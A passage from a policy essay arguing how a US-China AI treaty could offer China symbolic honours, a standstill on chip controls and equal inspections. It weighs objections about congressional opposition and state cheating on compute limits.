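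A less hostile reading is possible. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sees signs of a split in Washington, because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of a Commerce Department rule. In VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy under President Biden, attributes the rule to the scandal that had just forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Neither explanation could reassure Beijing much, because a policy that changes with a scandal is no more reliable than a hostile one, and the Commerce Department had previously told cloud companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power.

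Xi still welcomed Trump three days after the announcement, so chip policy does not undo every symbolic gesture. But the summit did not require China to stop training larger models. If Beijing were considering such a limit, it would have to ask whether its co-chair meant to treat it as an equal or to keep China at its current level.

Washington could repair some of the damage without selling China more chips. VOA notes that the November rule also covers Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the United States could hardly serve as co-chair with a country it lists alongside North Korea. It could give China a category of its own while keeping every licence requirement, which would be an almost purely symbolic change. A standstill would be worth more to Beijing. Under it, no government could impose new chip restrictions on a party that admits inspectors without giving four months' notice and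 defending them before the council. This would limit US freedom of action somewhat, but China would get no more chips than existing rules allow.

### How little material content would be enough?

Most proposals for AI agreements offer trailing states something material, usually a service or a share of the wealth. Scher and colleagues suggest security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scholefield and colleagues think sharing AI resources could attract states behind the frontier, and cite research suggesting it might also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. They also discuss a tougher approach, in which an international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

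*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an offer aimed directly at China. In one of its scenarios, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and a system that can do nearly all remote work, and China threatens war unless American development slows. The two countries agree that China may verify the slowdown, with most of the monitoring in the United States. China might also receive the previous generation of American models, or a direct share of the economic gains.

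Old models might be worth very little to China today. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so an American model released a year ago would probably be worse than what China already has. A three-month-old model would save China about four months, but that would transfer real capability. If Trump's estimate of the lead is more accurate, even the year-old model would have some value.

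For most of the thirty other states, a modest service could be enough. Suppose the United States set aside 1 percent of its 10 million chips to run finished models for hospitals, schools and ministries in those countries. Each state would get the use of about 3,300 of these 100,000 chips, which could stay under American control. Even if the recipients seized all of them and trained a single model, they would need more than nine months to reach the limit. Many of these governments have no plans for frontier training, so they would gain a useful service and give up almost nothing. India might want more, since it could reasonably prefer its own data centres to a service that the United States can switch off.

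China would want something different. The treaty's main benefit to Beijing is that American companies would stop training larger models, which matters far more than any seat or title. If China also got a standstill on chip controls and an equal part in inspections, it might not need free chips or model weights. This is a guess, and it assumes Beijing believes it can make enough chips itself. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If Chinese officials privately agree, they will also want access to American chips.

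### Four objections

Recognition could encourage China to ask for more. Beijing already cites understandings between the leaders as an argument against chip controls, and a Chinese co-chair could raise the subject at every meeting. Washington would then have given China a better platform for the demands it already makes and gained nothing in return.

Beijing would make these demands even without the chair, as it did in November. The treaty could also make them easier to refuse by limiting the council's remit on chips to the standstill, so that a request for more sales would need a separate negotiation. The joint chair's expiry after two years would also help, because China could not treat it as a permanent right. China might ask for an extension, but that would show that it valued the chair, and Washington could ask for something in exchange.

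The H200 story complicates the second objection, that a trailing power wants chips, not honours. If Beijing had wanted as many American chips as possible, 600,000 of them would not have been stuck in Hong Kong. It seems to care more about not depending on the United States. But this does not show that it would settle for honours. Its anger over the rental rule suggests that it still wants its companies to be able to rent chips abroad, perhaps because they could rent better chips than they could legally buy. The best reply to the objection is that the draft does not rely on honours alone. It also offers China a limit on its rival and some protection from new restrictions, and the honours make it easier for Beijing to accept the same limit without looking like the loser.

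The third objection concerns Washington and is, for now, the hardest to answer. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that the United States opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. In September he had ruled out "putting on brakes" and accused China of wanting to stop American progress. Congress also takes a hard line. The House passed its own bill against remote access in January, and John Moolenaar, who chairs its committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect American leadership. A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate.

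A president who wanted the agreement could instead point out that equal inspection would put American inspectors inside Chinese data centres, and that the limit would stop Chinese companies as well as American ones. He might also like an honour of his own. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing has said it respects the American wording on "super intelligence", so the American copy of the treaty could use Trump's name for AI. None of this would win 67 votes today. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their own agreement, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. The research centre and the panel could likewise begin without the limit, but China would then have the honours before anyone had accepted any restraint.

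Finally, a device might persuade a government to sign an agreement it has no intention of complying with, as with the Soviet Union and the biological weapons treaty. Finke assumes that neither side could remotely shut down the other's chips and concludes that a great power's main reason to comply would be its reputation. He adds that this reason is strongest if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain.

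A single site with enough chips to reach the limit in 100 days would be hard to hide from inspectors. Its 290,000 chips would draw roughly 400 megawatts, if each used about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Twenty smaller sites would be much easier to hide, so inspection could deter cheating but not rule it out.

Honours could add to the deterrent if a state could lose them. The treaty could suspend a party's chair, council vote and posts at the research centre as soon as inspectors reported that it had turned them away. The suspension would have to be automatic, because if it needed a change to the rules, the accused power could veto it. The precedents are discouraging, since Russia did not give way when it was excluded from the G8, nor did South Africa when it was removed from the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty should therefore return the honours on the day the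 inspectors get in, so that a government caught cheating has a reason to admit them rather than leave the treaty.
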